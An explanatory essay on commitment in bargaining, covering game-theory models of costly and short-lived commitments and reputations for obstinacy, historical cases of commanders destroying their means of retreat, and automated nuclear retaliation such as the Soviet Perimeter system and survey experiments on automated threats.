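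Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, kept the known costs but gave players whose demands clash one simultaneous choice, to stick or to accept the other's offer. Suppose each player pays 1 for every unit he concedes, and A demands 0.8. B could settle for 0.2, but he demands 0.45, so their demands exceed the total available by 0.25. If B conceded, he would get 0.2 and pay 0.25, which is worse than no deal, so he sticks. If A concedes, he gets 0.55 and pays 0.25, leaving him with 0.3, so he concedes and B gets 0.45. B can commit to his demand because A's large demand leaves him too little to make conceding worthwhile.

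In this version of Dutta's model, neither player can get more than two-thirds, because the other would respond as B did. The players foresee this and make compatible demands at once. Higher costs narrow the range further. If conceding costs each player 10 per unit, their shares must lie between about 48% and 52%. If it costs A 20 and B 10, A gets between 65% and 68%. As the costs grow without limit, the range shrinks to a single division, with the shares in the same ratio as the costs.

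Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, conclude from models of this kind that the parties reach an efficient agreement if a bargainer chooses whether to revoke his commitment, nothing random interferes, and everyone knows the costs. Commitment typically affects only how they divide the gains.

### Short-lived commitments and precedents

The outcome also depends on how long a commitment lasts. In the best-known model of bargaining over time, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two players take turns making offers while the value of an agreement shrinks with each round. If a unit received next round is worth 0.9 units now, the player who makes the first offer gets about 53% of the total, because the other would lose value by waiting for his own turn.

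Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, let both players commit at the start of every round to reject anything below a share of their choice. The commitment has a small cost, which rises with the share, and lapses at the end of the round. Only the responder, the player who will receive the offer, chooses to commit. The proposer will see his commitment before making her offer and can match it, so paying for a commitment of her own would gain her nothing. The responder therefore commits to the largest share the proposer would rather grant than wait for the next round. If waiting would bring an equal split, worth 0.45 of the total to her now, he commits to 0.55.

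The players agree at once, but the advantage shifts from the first proposer to the other player. As the number of rounds grows and the cost of commitment approaches zero, the first proposer's share falls from about 53% to about 47%, exactly the other player's share in Rubinstein's game. Miettinen and Perea stress that the commitments must be short-lived. Their example is delegates who leave after a failed round and return with new instructions. If commitments also bound the players in later rounds, the result would be inefficient.

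Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, studied commitments that decay at random, after which a negotiator can make a new one. The result is a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up, and they agree only after a delay. Dutta found that delay is possible even without lasting commitments. In his 2023 model, players whose demands clash can either concede and take a penalty or make new demands in the next period. They agree at once if they never keep to a plan that both would rather abandon, a condition Dutta uses to represent bargainers who are familiar with each other. Without that condition, they may open with extreme demands and soften them over time, though there is a limit to how long this can last.

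A concession can also set a precedent for later negotiations. In Pei's model, two players divide a new unit in every period. Each may stay flexible or pay a small cost to commit to a share of at least half. Incompatible commitments destroy that period's unit. If both players are flexible, they divide it as they did the last time they agreed. A player who gives way therefore accepts poor terms now and makes them the starting point for the next period.

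Pei shows that this can make the players less aggressive, even though a successful grab now improves a player's position in future periods. When the players are patient and lose little by committing, there are equilibria in which both commit to exactly half in almost every period. The commitment protects a player from setting a bad precedent. If the opponent demands everything, both players lose that period's unit, but the old terms survive. A player who expects his opponent to be committed to half gains nothing from demanding more.

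This arrangement lasts only if players occasionally demand everything. If both always committed to half, either could save the cost of committing by staying flexible, and the other would then take everything. In equilibrium, each player randomizes among demanding half, demanding everything and staying flexible, and the probability of demanding half approaches 1 as the players become more patient and the cost falls. If precedents evolved independently of what the players did, nobody would commit to less than the whole unit. Pei shows only that fair division is possible. The same game also has wasteful equilibria, and nothing in the model guarantees that the players will coordinate on the fair one.

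### Imitating the obstinate

In all of these models, the players deliberately commit themselves. But a bargainer may also benefit from seeming unable to give way. Schelling imagined a man who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Schelling added that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man.

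Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul turned this observation into a theory in 2000. They supposed there is a small chance that each bargainer will never accept less than he has demanded. An ordinary bargainer can make the same demand and hope that the other mistakes him for someone who will never give in. Since both can do this, each waits for the other to concede. Wolitzky works out the consequences, and a numerical example shows the steps.

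Suppose A and B each demand 60% of a unit, each day of delay reduces its value to both of them by 1%, and each believes there is a 1% chance that the other is obstinate. A could accept B's offer of 0.4 today. Waiting a day loses him 1% of that, or 0.004, but gains him an extra 0.2 if B gives in. A is willing to wait only if there is at least about a 2% chance each day that B will give in, and B reasons the same way about A. In equilibrium, each gives in at that rate. The other would concede immediately if the rate were lower, and would not concede for as long as it was higher.

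Each day that A holds out, the probability B assigns to A being obstinate grows by about 2%, compounding daily, so it rises from 1% to certainty in about 230 days. By then any ordinary bargainer has given in. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both are obstinate, in which case they never agree.

An ordinary bargainer gains nothing on average from this contest, because he is always indifferent between waiting and conceding. He can expect no more than the 0.4 he could have had by conceding on the first day. Two ordinary bargainers together expect 0.8, so the delay wastes all of the 0.2 they were fighting over.

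### Why modest demands win

The contest changes if B demands 70% while A still demands 60%. B is offering A only 0.3, so A loses 0.003 a day by waiting. B loses 0.004 a day, because A is offering 0.4. Either gains 0.3 if the other gives in. To keep B willing to wait, A must give in at a rate of about 1.3% a day, while B need only give in at 1%. Because B expects A to give in sooner, A's holding out is stronger evidence of obstinacy. If these rates applied from the start, B would be certain that A was obstinate after about 345 days, while A would be certain about B only after about 460.

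This cannot be an equilibrium, because once B was certain that A would never yield, he would have no reason to wait another 115 days. B must therefore give in at the very start with a probability of about 68%. If he doesn't, A thinks he is more likely to be obstinate, and the two now become certain of each other's obstinacy on the same day. A can expect about 0.5 overall, and an ordinary B gets 0.4. If A had matched B's demand for 70%, each would have expected only 0.3. Patience and a stronger prior reputation for obstinacy help for the same reason.

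The rarer obstinate people are, the more likely the greedier player is to give in at once. If only one person in a million is obstinate, B has about a 97% chance of doing so. That raises A's expected share to about 0.59, while an ordinary B still gets 0.4. Abreu and Gul showed that if bargainers can imitate many different types of obstinate person, and such people are very rare, each side makes a moderate demand and they agree almost at once. Their shares depend on how patient they are, as in Rubinstein's model, and equally patient players get half each. If they could imitate only obstinate people who demanded 60%, the long wait would remain however rare such people were.

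The players in this example can only hold out or concede, but Abreu and Gul showed that letting them revise their offers makes little difference. A bargainer who softens his demand reveals that he is not obstinate. His opponent, who may still be obstinate, will keep insisting on his own demand, so the first bargainer can expect little more than what he has already been offered. Changing an offer therefore has nearly the same effect as conceding. Who makes the offers also matters little, even if one side makes them a hundred times as often.

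The theory explains why people wait better than it explains how they settle. It predicts a long silence followed by one side's complete surrender, a prediction Wolitzky calls contrary to the facts. Studies of union contracts find more compromise than such models predict and few complete concessions. Detailed records of bargaining, including offers on eBay, show substantial delay, but they also show people splitting the difference or failing to agree.

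Later versions come somewhat closer. In a 2016 model by Jack Fanning, the bargainers face a deadline but don't know exactly when it will fall. Agreements are common at the start and as the deadline approaches, with a lull in between. Miettinen and Perea note that, in a 2002 model by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel, the option of leaving the negotiation could remove the advantage of a reputation for stubbornness altogether. But in a later model, where the outside option is to find another partner and bargain again, waste can persist even when obstinate people are extremely rare.

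### Agreement or breakdown

The danger is greatest when bargainers must commit at the same time, do not know whose commitment will hold, and cannot adjust their positions afterwards. Miettinen (2022), in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, surveyed this century's work on deliberate commitments and concluded that inefficiency may be unavoidable when commitments are costly and uncertain to succeed. Agreement is easier if one side can see the other's position before settling its own, as the proposer can in Miettinen and Perea, or if both can work out who would give in after a clash, as in Dutta's example.

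When both sides can make commitments that always succeed, cost nothing and last forever, any equilibrium of the original bargaining game remains possible, according to two 2009 papers cited by Chlaß and Miettinen. Two players who could have split the surplus equally therefore still can. If commitment carries even a small cost, as in Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2007 model, the equal split is no longer an equilibrium, because each player would rather leave the cost of protecting it to the other.

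With more than two parties, the outcome depends on whether all of them must agree. In the model in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, players declare before each vote that they will reject any proposal giving them less than a certain share, and each declaration binds with a given probability. If the vote must be unanimous, there is always an inefficient equilibrium, and efficient ones exist only if declarations are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. Under any majority or supermajority rule, every equilibrium is efficient. This is probably because a proposer who does not need every vote can leave out a player who has committed to too large a share, so making such a commitment is risky.

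## Did commanders burn their ships, and did it help them?

A commander who burns his ships can influence both his own soldiers and the enemy, but stories about such commanders seldom separate the two effects. His soldiers can no longer escape while others fight. Burning the ships may also change what the enemy does, if the enemy sees it and can still withdraw, and only this effect gives him leverage over an opponent.

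### His own men and the enemy

Suppose an army has landed on a hostile coast and each soldier wants only to survive. The table shows invented figures for his chance of dying.

| | The line holds | The line breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **With ships, he stands** | 5% | 60% |
| **With ships, he runs** | 1% | 20% |
| **Without ships, he stands** | 5% | 60% |
| **Without ships, he runs** | 30% | 60% |

With ships on the beach, each soldier is safer running, whatever the others do. So everyone runs, the line breaks, and each man faces a 20% risk instead of the 5% he would have faced if they had all stood and the line had held. This is a prisoner's dilemma among soldiers on the same side. Without ships, running from a line that holds raises a man's risk from 5% to 30%, and running from a broken line doesn't help him, so he stands. Burning the ships has this effect even if the enemy doesn't know about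 it.

An army can stand and fight and still lose. If its line holds with probability *w*, each man's risk without ships is 60% − 55% × *w*, which is lower than the 20% risk with ships only when *w* is above about 73%. If *w* is lower than that, the soldiers would be safer with the ships, but a general who cares more about victory than about their lives may burn the ships anyway.

Burning ships can influence the enemy only if he sees the fire, knows what it means and can still withdraw, because otherwise he doesn't have the last clear chance to avoid a battle. Even then, he can often keep his distance and wait, unlike the drivers in chicken, while the army without ships still has to find food.

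### Agathocles in Africa

In 310 BC Agathocles, the tyrant of Syracuse in Sicily, was losing a war against Carthage. He slipped out of his blockaded city with 60 ships, landed in North Africa with up to 14,000 men and burned the fleet. The fullest surviving account is by Diodorus, a Sicilian who wrote about 250 years later. The classicist Tim Rood points out that Diodorus also mentioned the burning in his history of Alexander the Great, and claimed that it made the men "fight like heroes". In Rood's reading, the comparison with Alexander, which the other historians of Alexander do not make, seems to magnify Agathocles' achievement.

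Agathocles also had a more practical motive for burning his ships. World History Encyclopedia's *Agathocles of Syracuse* notes that this saved him from leaving troops behind to guard them.

According to Diodorus, the Carthaginian crews who had pursued Agathocles' fleet saw the fire and were pleased at first, because they thought he had burned his ships out of fear. They changed their minds when his army marched inland. They collected the bronze rams from the burnt ships, and the Carthaginian general in Sicily sent these into Syracuse as proof that Agathocles and his army had perished. He demanded that the city surrender, and it nearly did.

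Agathocles won his first battle against a much larger army. His men's desperation may have helped, but so did the Carthaginians' divided command. One of their two generals died in the fighting. Diodorus says the other withdrew on purpose because he hoped to seize power in Carthage and did not want the invaders beaten too soon.

By 307 BC the war had turned against Agathocles. The Carthaginians, camped on high ground with plenty of food, chose to starve his army out rather than risk a battle against men who had no thought of safety. Agathocles attacked the camp and lost about 3,000 men. He had built new warships since the landing and had already been home to Sicily and back, but he had no transports for the whole army, so the burning committed his soldiers far more than it committed him. He tried to leave secretly with a few companions. His soldiers seized him and put him in chains, then let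 him go during a night of panic, and he sailed without them. They killed the sons he had left behind and made peace with Carthage in return for 300 talents and the offer of a town in Sicily.

### With a river behind them

The Chinese proverbs "break the pots and sink the boats" and "fight with one's back to the water" describe this kind of resolve, and each comes from a military victory. Both stories come from the court historian Sima Qian, who wrote his *Shiji* between 109 and 91 BC, about a century after the events.

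In 207 BC the rebel general Xiang Yu marched to relieve the city of Julu, which Qin dynasty armies were besieging. After crossing the river, he sank his boats, smashed the cooking pots, burned the huts and kept only three days' food. According to Sima Qian, he did this to show his soldiers that they must fight to the death. They won nine engagements and broke the siege. But according to New World Encyclopedia's *Xiang Yu*, he had also cut the besiegers' supply lines before the main battle, which would have weakened them whatever his own men felt. The victory greatly impressed his allies, whose armies had watched from behind their ramparts, and their generals then accepted him as commander of them all.

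A few years later Han Xin, who served Xiang Yu's rival, the future founder of the Han dynasty, attacked the kingdom of Zhao through the Jingxing pass. He posted 10,000 men with their backs to a river. The Zhao soldiers laughed at this because military manuals advised against it. Han Xin then attacked, pretended to flee towards the river, and drew the Zhao army out of its camp. His men at the river had nowhere to retreat, and they held. Meanwhile 2,000 horsemen he had hidden in the hills rode into the empty camp and put up Han flags. The Zhao soldiers turned back, saw the flags and panicked.

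When his officers asked why he had broken the rules, Han Xin replied that his troops were untrained, like a market crowd driven into battle, and would all have run if he had left them a way out, which is the reasoning in the table. The position helped him against the enemy because they mistook it for a blunder and attacked. A Zhao adviser had proposed blocking the pass behind him, cutting off his supplies and refusing battle. This plan would have made the river useless to Han Xin, but the Zhao commander rejected it.

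The Korean general Sin Rip tried something similar against a Japanese invasion in 1592. His subordinates urged him to defend a mountain pass, but he chose open ground near Chungju with a river behind him, partly because he relied on cavalry and partly because he expected inexperienced troops to run if they could. By a common estimate, he had about 8,000 men. The Japanese had more than twice as many and carried many firearms, and the Korean horses struggled in the wet fields. The Japanese destroyed his army, Sin Rip drowned himself, and the king left Seoul within days.

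Removing the retreat can keep soldiers in a battle, but they still need a way to win it. Sin Rip and Han Xin both used it to solve the same difficulty with their men. Han Xin also had a plan for beating the enemy while his men held on, but Sin Rip's men had no way to counter the guns.

### Julian on the Tigris

The Roman emperor Julian burned his fleet outside the Persian capital, Ctesiphon, in AD 363. Of the ancient cases, this one has the best witness, Ammianus Marcellinus, who served in the campaign. In his *Res Gestae*, written some thirty years later, he described the hunger and the retreat as things that happened to "us".

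In his account, Julian burned the ships to keep them from the Persians and to free the nearly 20,000 soldiers who had been moving and steering them. The account doesn't mention stiffening the army's resolve. Julian kept twelve of the smaller vessels to carry on wagons and use for bridges. The soldiers protested that if dry country or mountains forced them back, they could not return to the water. Deserters who had joined the Romans confessed under torture to deceiving them. Julian then ordered the army to put the fire out, but it was too late to save any except the twelve. The Christian writer Gregory of Nazianzus, who was hostile to Julian, claimed that a Persian posing as a defector had talked him into the burning, which would mean the enemy wanted the ships destroyed.

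The Persians burned the crops in front of the Roman army, which had too few boats left to bridge the river. Julian died of a wound, and the soldiers chose an officer named Jovian to succeed him. The Persian king, Shapur, then opened peace talks, although the Romans were starving. Ammianus explained that Shapur was afraid because the Romans could still raise troops in their provinces and had a second army in Mesopotamia, and because 500 of their men had just swum the flooded river and killed his guards.

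The talks lasted four days, and Ammianus complained that the army could have used that time to withdraw to safety in Corduena, a Roman region a hundred miles away. Jovian surrendered five provinces, fifteen fortresses and the strongholds of Nisibis and Singara. The later historian Zosimus listed much the same terms. Both sides had reason to want a settlement, but only Shapur could wait for one. In the bargaining models above, the more patient side gets more, and the loss of the fleet had helped make the Romans impatient.

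### Tariq and Cortés

Tariq ibn Ziyad, who led the Muslim invasion of Spain in 711, is supposed to have burned his boats and told his men that the sea was behind them and the enemy in front. The earliest known mention of the burning is by the geographer al-Idrisi, more than 400 years later. Earlier Arabic accounts describe borrowed boats that ferried the army across in relays. If Tariq depended on these boats for reinforcements, he had good reason to keep them, so the story is weak evidence of what he did.

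The case of Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519, is much better documented. He was defying Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, who had sent him out and then tried to recall him. Some of the men loyal to Velázquez plotted to take a ship and warn the governor, and Cortés hanged two of them. In a letter to the king in October 1520, Cortés wrote that he had prevented another attempt by running the ships ashore, and he did not mention a fire. He wrote that he had used the pretext that the ships were no longer fit to sail, and that everyone then lost hope of leaving.

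Bernal Díaz, a soldier on Cortés's expedition who wrote his memoirs decades later, recalled that the men first took the anchors, cables, sails and anything else useful off the ships, and that most of the sailors joined the infantry. Modern historians such as Matthew Restall conclude that Cortés grounded or scuttled the ships and treat the fire as a later legend.

Because Cortés grounded his ships instead of burning them, he kept the parts that were hardest to replace. His shipwrights later used the ironwork and rigging in the small warships that attacked the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, from the lake around it. He had also sent one ship to Spain to plead his case with the king before he grounded the rest. Grounding the ships removed his men's easiest way out but left him able to build new ones when he needed them.

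Cortés feared that one faction would sail to Cuba and return with a force to arrest him, whereas Han Xin was trying to stop a panic in battle. The table would describe Cortés's problem badly, because the men in that faction did not want his expedition to succeed, and the loss of the ships was a defeat for them.

### Leaving the enemy a way out

*The Art of War*, the Chinese treatise attributed to Sun Tzu, advises a general to put his own soldiers where they cannot escape, but to leave an outlet when he surrounds an enemy. Both recommendations follow from the table. Soldiers will flee if they can, so a general wants the enemy's men to have ships and his own men to have none. Leaving an outlet need not be merciful, since the later commentator Du Mu explained that enemy soldiers should see a road to safety so that they do not fight with the courage of despair, and that the general can then crush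 them.

Schelling found the same idea in the Greek soldier and writer Xenophon, whose troops once faced the enemy with a ravine at their backs. Xenophon told an anxious colleague that he wanted the enemy to think retreat was easy in every direction, but that his own men should see from their position that only victory could save them.

A surrounded army that understands why the enemy left an outlet can close it. Sun Tzu recommended this too, and Du Mu gave an example from AD 532. A much larger army had surrounded the general Gao Huan but left gaps in its lines. Gao Huan blocked the gaps with oxen and donkeys roped together. His men saw that they must win or die, and they broke the encirclement.

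A commander who wants the enemy to give way without a fight has even more reason to leave them a way to retreat. Burning his own ships can pressure them to withdraw only if they have somewhere to go. If he has also cut off their retreat, neither side can withdraw, and the soldiers on both sides have a reason to fight to the death.

### Why the victories are remembered

These cases are a poor sample for judging the tactic. Suppose that 100 commanders destroyed their means of retreat and 30 of them won, the same proportion as among commanders who kept theirs. If later writers recorded every victory but only one defeat in five, readers would find 30 victories and 14 defeats and conclude that the tactic succeeds about two times in three, even though it made no difference.

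Defeats can drop out of the record in several ways. An army destroyed with its back to a river may leave nobody to explain why it was there. When the story survives, people may treat it as an example of something else. Julian's burning of his ships became an example of rashness, and Sin Rip's position became an example of badly chosen ground. Agathocles counts as a success only if the story stops after his first battle.

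The burning was also added to the story of some victories later, as probably happened with Tariq's. A fair test would have to compare commanders who burned their ships with commanders who kept them, but nobody makes proverbs about generals who won with their ships intact. The stories are therefore better evidence of what commanders were trying to do than of whether it worked. Han Xin's explanation, Cortés's letter and Sima Qian's account of Xiang Yu all indicate that the commander was worried about his own men.

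### Did any enemy give way?

There is no clear case of an enemy withdrawing because he saw that an army had destroyed its own means of retreat. The Zhao army attacked. Carthage did bring some troops home from Sicily, but it would have had the same reason to do so if Agathocles had kept his fleet. When the Carthaginians finally took account of his men's desperation, they stayed in their camp. Shapur's case comes closer, since he offered terms to a trapped army that he might have starved. But most of what frightened him, such as the second Roman army, had nothing to do with the missing ships, and he obtained nearly everything he asked for.

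The best example of leverage comes from Mexico, though Cortés does not seem to have planned it. According to Bernal Díaz, the Aztec ruler Moctezuma, whom the Spaniards said they were holding captive, warned Cortés in the spring of 1520 to leave the country or die. Cortés answered that he had no ships, and asked for time and for carpenters to help build three. Moctezuma agreed to both. A demand to leave at once has little force against someone who visibly cannot comply, so grounding his ships had gained Cortés a delay. The delay lasted until a fleet arrived from Cuba with orders to arrest Cortés, and Moctezuma pointed out that Cortés now had all the ships he needed.

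## Does automatic retaliation make a threat work?

The soldiers who lost their ships still had a reason to fight, because fighting was their best chance of survival. But a government that has just suffered a nuclear attack may have no reason to strike back. Retaliation would not restore its cities and might provoke a second attack on the survivors. An enemy may therefore doubt the government's threat to retaliate, as with the driver who threatens to crash. The enemy may also hope to kill the leaders, or cut off their communications, before they can give the order.

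These doubts matter less when the threatened harm is very large. Suppose an attacker would gain 1 if nobody struck back and lose 99 if somebody did. If the chance of retaliation is *p*, he gains 1 − 100*p* on average, so any chance above 1% should deter him. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, accept that nuclear weapons seem to deter major attacks on the countries that have them.

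The doubts are more serious when a government threatens nuclear war over something smaller than its own survival. The French president Charles de Gaulle questioned whether the United States would "trade New York for Paris". In 2017, the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defence, and concluded that other nuclear threats are too hard to believe.

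A machine that retaliates without a further decision would remove both doubts. A computer will retaliate even when doing so is pointless or suicidal, unless its programmers program it to account for the consequences.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard described on American radio a weapon that could spread fallout across the whole planet. In *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real*, Smith describes it as one or more huge hydrogen bombs jacketed with cobalt. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, imagined giving such a weapon an automatic trigger and called the result a doomsday machine. In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, sensors across the United States send signals to a computer. If, say, five nuclear weapons explode over the country, the computer sets off a device that can kill everyone on earth.

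He did not recommend building one. He wanted a deterrent to be frightening, certain to work, persuasive, cheap, safe from accidents and controllable, and he granted that the machine would do well on most of these. He objected mainly that nobody could control it. Even if it made an attack as unlikely as possible, a single failure would kill everyone, and nobody could limit the damage once it began.

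Kahn also considered a version that would go off if the Soviet Union broke any rule on a published list. This would extend the threat to offences less serious than a nuclear attack, for which human threats are hardest to believe. But its owners would have to write every rule in advance, and a dispute about what a rule meant could end the human race.

### Leaving something to chance

Schelling proposed a different solution that same year in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A government that could never credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still take steps that might lead to one. He called this a threat that leaves something to chance. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their paper, retell his example of two mountain climbers tied together. If one threatens to jump unless the other gives in, the other need not believe him. But if he moves closer to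 the edge, he could slip and take them both down, so the other may give in to get him to step back.

Suppose two governments are in a dispute worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and each would lose 100 in a nuclear war. Neither would deliberately start a war over so little. But a crisis with a 2% chance of ending in war means an average loss of about 2 for each side, which is more than the first government could gain from the dispute and less than the second could. The first therefore has reason to give way. Schelling described such crises as competitions in risk-taking, in which nerve matters more than strength.

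Both sides can still step back from this kind of threat. The risk lasts only as long as the crisis, whereas Kahn's machine stays on and its owners cannot call it off. But the climber's threat can kill him even if his partner was about to give in. A government that got through ten such crises, each with a 2% chance of war, would have run a total risk of about 18%.

Governments can create this kind of risk by putting their forces on hair-trigger alert or by letting lower-ranking officers launch nuclear weapons. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. Under either arrangement, someone must still decide to launch, barring an accident.

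### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet Perimeter system, often known as "Dead Hand", is the closest real counterpart to Kahn's machine. Schwartz and Horowitz describe it as semi-autonomous. Once activated, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If there was no link, it transferred launch authority to an official in a protected bunker.

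In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Pavel Podvig (2025) gives a more cautious account, with people involved at every stage. In peacetime, Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the early-warning system reported an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff, the central military command, would set up a conference call with the political and military leaders. If they agreed, they would send a preliminary command from portable terminals known as "nuclear suitcases". That command made it possible to transmit a launch order but did not itself order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, usually nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the leaders could still choose not to respond.

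The preliminary command also authorized at least one reserve command post to order a launch. Its crew first had to confirm that nuclear explosions had occurred and that they had lost both the leadership and the General Staff's command post. They could then use Perimeter, which Podvig describes as a communication system. It launches command rockets that broadcast the order directly to individual missile silos in case other links have failed.

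Podvig says no outsider knows how much freedom the crew would have had. The designers considered removing that freedom. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) describes a version in which the command rockets, once somebody had activated the system, would launch by themselves unless they were ordered to stop within a set time. The planners abandoned this version because they might not have been able to stop the process.

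Perimeter therefore deals with only one of the two doubts. An enemy can no longer expect to prevent retaliation by killing the leaders, but he can still hope that the crew in the bunker will see no point in retaliating.

### Why keep it secret?

In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but has not yet announced it. Dr. Strangelove complains that keeping the machine secret defeats its purpose. A buyer who bets against himself without telling the seller makes the same mistake. The real Soviet Union did not announce Perimeter either. In a KPBS (2009) interview about the system, which KPBS dated to 1984, the presenter said that few people had known of it until recently.

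One Soviet official did see the need for publicity. Podvig's 2006 post *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* quotes a 1985 document by Oleg Belyakov, who oversaw military industry for the Communist Party's Central Committee. Belyakov complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system, which the leaders would activate in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary". The idea lacked support among the leaders, and Podvig concludes that the system never operated this way.

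Perimeter could be useful even if it was kept secret, because it could also influence Soviet leaders. A leader who fears that the first explosions will destroy his ability to respond has a reason to launch as soon as he receives a warning. If he trusts the reserve command post, he can wait to find out whether the warning is true. Podvig says that Soviet forces were not under pressure to "use them or lose them". One Soviet document suggests that even if only 15% of the mobile missile launchers survived an attack, they could destroy 80 targets in the United States.

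An announcement might not have convinced the Americans anyway. When the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, many were sceptical. But secrecy was also risky, because an American planner who knew nothing of the reserve command post might have overestimated what a strike on Moscow could achieve.

### The mountain in the Urals

In September 2026, the Danish outlet Danwatch published *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), a report on Perimeter based on its investigation with *The Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group. Using more than two million procurement documents, Danwatch traced large purchases between 2018 and 2024 for Object 1335, a command bunker inside a mountain in the Urals. The purchases included more than 600 kilometres of electric cable and enough steel for three Eiffel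 Towers.

Some of the evidence that the bunker houses Perimeter comes from Russian officers. The Insider reports that a retired major general, V. G. Khalin, wrote in 2022 of work to put Perimeter's automation system on experimental duty there. A colonel wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on combat duty two years earlier. In 2026 Khalin added that it had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

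Podvig accepted that Russia had built the facility but denied that Russia had reactivated anything. "Nothing was ever deactivated," he told The Insider. He repeated that Perimeter is a backup communication system whose rockets launch only when a person at a central or reserve command post gives the order. Khalin's remark doesn't settle the matter, because a system may be able to work automatically without ever being set to do so. The purchases show how much Russia spent on a bunker that could survive an attack, but they aren't evidence that Russia has removed people from the launch decision.

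They may also have been a signal. According to Інше ТВ's *Що таке "Мертва рука" Путіна. Для чого РФ відновила ядерний проєкт «Периметр»* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the investigation, many military analysts believe Russia deliberately left the tenders and building work visible. Vladimir Putin also spoke publicly in 2020 about creating an "absolutely protected" command post. But Danwatch says Russian authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access to the procurement database, which they would have had little reason to do if they wanted foreigners to read it.

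### An experiment on automated threats

Since no government is known to have threatened another with an automatic nuclear launch, Schwartz and Horowitz used surveys to test such threats. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Estonia belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to defend one another. In the scenario, Putin announces that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

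In the first study, 800 British citizens read one of two versions of a Russian threat in September 2023. In one, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, a computer would make it, and artificial intelligence would launch the weapon automatically if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated version, they also confirmed that the system was on. Both threats were public, so any audience cost of backing down applied to both.

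Participants who read the automated version thought Russia was more likely to use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the threat, by an average of 12.3 percentage points. They also thought an accidental launch was more likely, by over 13 points. Among them, 20% strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9% of those who read the human version. Automation did not significantly increase how threatening participants found Russia or their support for military spending, perhaps because the human threat was already alarming.

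The second study, in February 2024, used about 1,060 British citizens. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences saying that a computer or Putin would make the final decision, because a real system might well include a way to override it. In the third study, in October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) read both versions of the revised text in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | Study 1: 800 citizens | Study 2: about 1,060 citizens | Study 3: 117 MPs |
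|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seems more likely if NATO defies the threat | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| Less willingness to defy the threat | Yes | Not statistically significant | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Accidental use seems more likely | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent". Their theory was that automation makes a threat more believable, which in turn makes people more willing to back down. Only the first study supports both steps. In the second, people found the automated threat more believable but were not clearly more willing to back down. The MPs were more willing to back down even though they did not find the automated threat more believable.

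Schwartz and Horowitz offer two possible reasons for the MPs' answers. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, partly because nobody can reason with one, so they avoided the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automatic system would give them a better excuse to offer the public for backing down. The second reason resembles Schelling's advice to give an opponent an excuse to retreat. If this explanation is right, automation can gain a concession without making the threat more credible.

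In one respect, the wording of the threat made more difference than automation. The 2025 version of the paper reports that everyone in the first study began with a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. After that warning, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and 54% supported ignoring it. After an explicit nuclear threat, whether automated or not, 56% expected nuclear use and 45% supported defiance. A government might therefore gain a good deal by making its threat explicit, without automating retaliation.

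Strategists call a threat meant to prevent an act deterrence, and a threat meant to bring one about compellence. Compellence is usually harder because everyone can see that the victim gave in. Putin's threat could count as either, since it aims both to prevent a NATO attack and to make NATO abandon a promise to an ally. The scenario is far from retaliation for a nuclear attack, because the invader uses the machine to keep what he has taken. A device that strengthens defensive threats may therefore strengthen offensive ones too.

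The surveys also leave out much of the difficulty of making a commitment. In them, intelligence agencies tell participants that the system is on. A real government would have to convince its enemies of this, and one that feared an accident would have a reason to claim the system was on when it was off. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could demonstrate the system or make public and private statements about it, and they argue that even partial belief could help.

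A target might also defy a threat it believed. In the first study, between 42% and 47% of participants still supported defying the threat. If NATO did what those participants wanted and the machine worked as described, the machine would launch a nuclear weapon even if Putin had been bluffing or had changed his mind.

### How rare must false triggers be?

Suppose a country has a 1% chance of suffering a nuclear attack each year, and an automatic device would cut this by 0.8 percentage points, to 0.2%, but might launch by mistake. If a mistaken launch is as bad as an attack, the device lowers the total risk only if the chance of a mistaken launch is below 0.8% a year. At exactly 0.8%, the total risk is about 1% a year with or without the device, which amounts to about a 40% chance of disaster over 50 years.

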